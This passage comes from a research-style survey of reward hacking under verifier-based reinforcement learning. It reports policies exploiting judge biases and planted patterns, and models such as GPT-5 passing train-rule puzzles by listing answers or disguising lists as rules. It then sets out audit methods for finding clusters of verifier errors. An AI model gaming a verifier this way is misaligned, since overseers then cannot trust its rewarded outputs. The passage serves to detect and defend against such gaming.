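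If 4% of 256 responses consist of "{" and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, the exposure is about 6.5. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses contained any of these patterns, and the policy learned none of them in three runs without intervention. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it to produce each pattern in a small share of its responses before reinforcement learning.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12. The policy learned no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in those runs. The study used a single 1.5-billion-parameter policy and patterns that the researchers had planted, so the threshold probably won't carry over to other settings. The ranking by exposure is more likely to carry over, because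 a policy learns only from responses that it both produces and gets rewarded for.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to these early in training, so an accepted "{" had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. A pattern becomes more common only if the judges accept it more often than the policy's other responses, which is hard when most of those are right. This also fits the failure of "python" to spread when it was rewarded half the time. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the entire gap.

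Judges that grade against a list of criteria have similar weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave such judges known biases, such as a preference for a certain tone or for self-praise. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. So a run that shows no sign of trouble after 100 steps may still develop it later.

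### The same strategy with different content

Responses that share a strategy may have little text in common, so the strategy can be harder to find than a keyword, which is easy to search for. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees several eastbound and westbound trains and must find the rule that separates them. For example, if train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

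The verifier checks only whether the submitted rule gives each train the right direction. A model can pass by only listing directions, such as "train 0 goes east". This works on every puzzle, although the list is different each time. The list was less obvious in some responses. In one, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a proper rule, but its conditions named the individual cars of the eastbound trains.

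To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but left their colors and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after this change, but a list fails because the names it mentions no longer exist. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one.

| Model | Shortcuts on 500 easier puzzles | Shortcuts on 500 harder puzzles |
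|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, trained for longer | 3 | 10 |

Models without RLVR, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, took no shortcuts. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume which ones had gone through RLVR. The models also differ in many other ways, and two OLMo-3 models with RLVR took no shortcuts either.

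Helff and colleagues found stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. The original verifier rewarded one copy, and the version with renamed trains rewarded the other. With the original verifier, the training reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles stalled, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

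The preference for hard puzzles in the table fits the way GRPO favors rare successes, because a list may be the only response that earns the reward on a hard puzzle. The late start also resembles the pattern with rare phrases, since a list has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it. Helff and colleagues did not measure how often the untrained model wrote lists, so this explanation is a guess.

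### How to test for a cluster

A useful first step is to check a random sample of grades by a more reliable method, such as human review or a much larger set of tests, and sort the errors by features such as the topic, the source, the annotator, the type and size of the answer, and the model that wrote the tests. Suppose the check finds 200 mistakes in 10,000 problems, and 500 of the problems come from one textbook. If the mistakes are unrelated to the source, about 10 of them should come from that textbook, give or take 3. Finding 30 would be strong evidence of a cluster. Among a hundred features, a few will reach 16 or 17 mistakes by chance, so counts like those need to be checked in a second sample.

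Features of the response need a different comparison, between wrong responses with the feature and wrong responses without it. If the verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers that end in a round number and 2% of other wrong answers, a policy can raise its reward by rounding. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and breaking the results down by category. A fixed set of old responses can miss behavior the policy has developed since.

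Once an auditor finds one shared error, a targeted search for more cases often takes little effort. After Jin and colleagues spotted a recurring mistake in BIRD, they checked other questions about the same database for it.

A verifier can also be tested without any training. Xin changed correct answers to make them wrong, so every answer the verifier accepted was an error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding a verifier many unusual inputs before training to expose such defects. These methods show what the verifier accepts but not what the policy will do. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure also counts how often the policy produces each pattern.

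The most informative number to track during training is the share of wrong responses that earn the reward. It stays about the same if errors are random, but grows if the policy is learning to exploit a cluster, as happened with near-miss answers. The flat share of suspect programs in the MBPP experiment was evidence against such learning. Lyu and colleagues sampled 200 responses every ten steps and raised an alarm if the share of wrong responses that passed with a given pattern was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks.

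A growing share can also come from memorization if training repeats the same problems, so the check should use new problems and compare those with and without the suspected feature. For the DISTINCT omission, one could write new database questions, some where duplicates matter and some where they don't, and count how often the model leaves the keyword out before and after training.

Auditors can look for a cluster of mistakes without first guessing which feature they share. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made it answer immediately. A model that uses a loophole tends to earn the reward early because it doesn't need the rest of its reasoning. In one experiment, about a quarter of the training problems, all from a collection of olympiad questions, contained a hint that gave away the answer, and the model learned to use the hint when it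 was there. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by how early they earned the reward, then had them compared by a language model, which correctly identified the planted loophole involving the question ID. They caution that loopholes in real datasets may be subtler.

### What such a search can miss

A small audit can miss a cluster of mistakes large enough to affect training. If an audit of 300 wrong responses finds no false positives, the true rate could still be 1%. In a run with 256 responses per step, 80% of them wrong, a 1% rate would mean about two rewarded mistakes per step. If they all followed the same pattern, its exposure would be slightly above the level at which models began to learn such patterns in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

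Clusters can also appear after an audit. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second pattern replaced the first, and some of these later patterns had too little exposure before training to cause concern. Once the policy mostly produced the first pattern, another could gain on it only if the judge accepted that other pattern even more often. An audit of the starting policy would have identified the first pattern to dominate but missed the one that dominated at the end.

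A search by category can miss clusters that the chosen features don't capture. A cluster may depend on a combination of features, such as long answers to questions from one source, or on a similarity that the policy can detect but people have no name for. New tests from the model that wrote the faulty ones, or a second judge with similar biases, may miss the same errors. Measuring accuracy won't reveal every learned behavior either. Starting with "Certainly" doesn't make an answer wrong, so a model can keep the habit while its accuracy recovers.

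More data from the training run can't solve this problem by itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect whether the verifier has accepted errors or to identify them. A log of prompts, responses and rewards looks the same whether a rewarded answer is right or the verifier is wrong about it. Telling these cases apart requires an independent source of correct grades. In their experiments, having such grades for only some of the responses was enough to make accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common.
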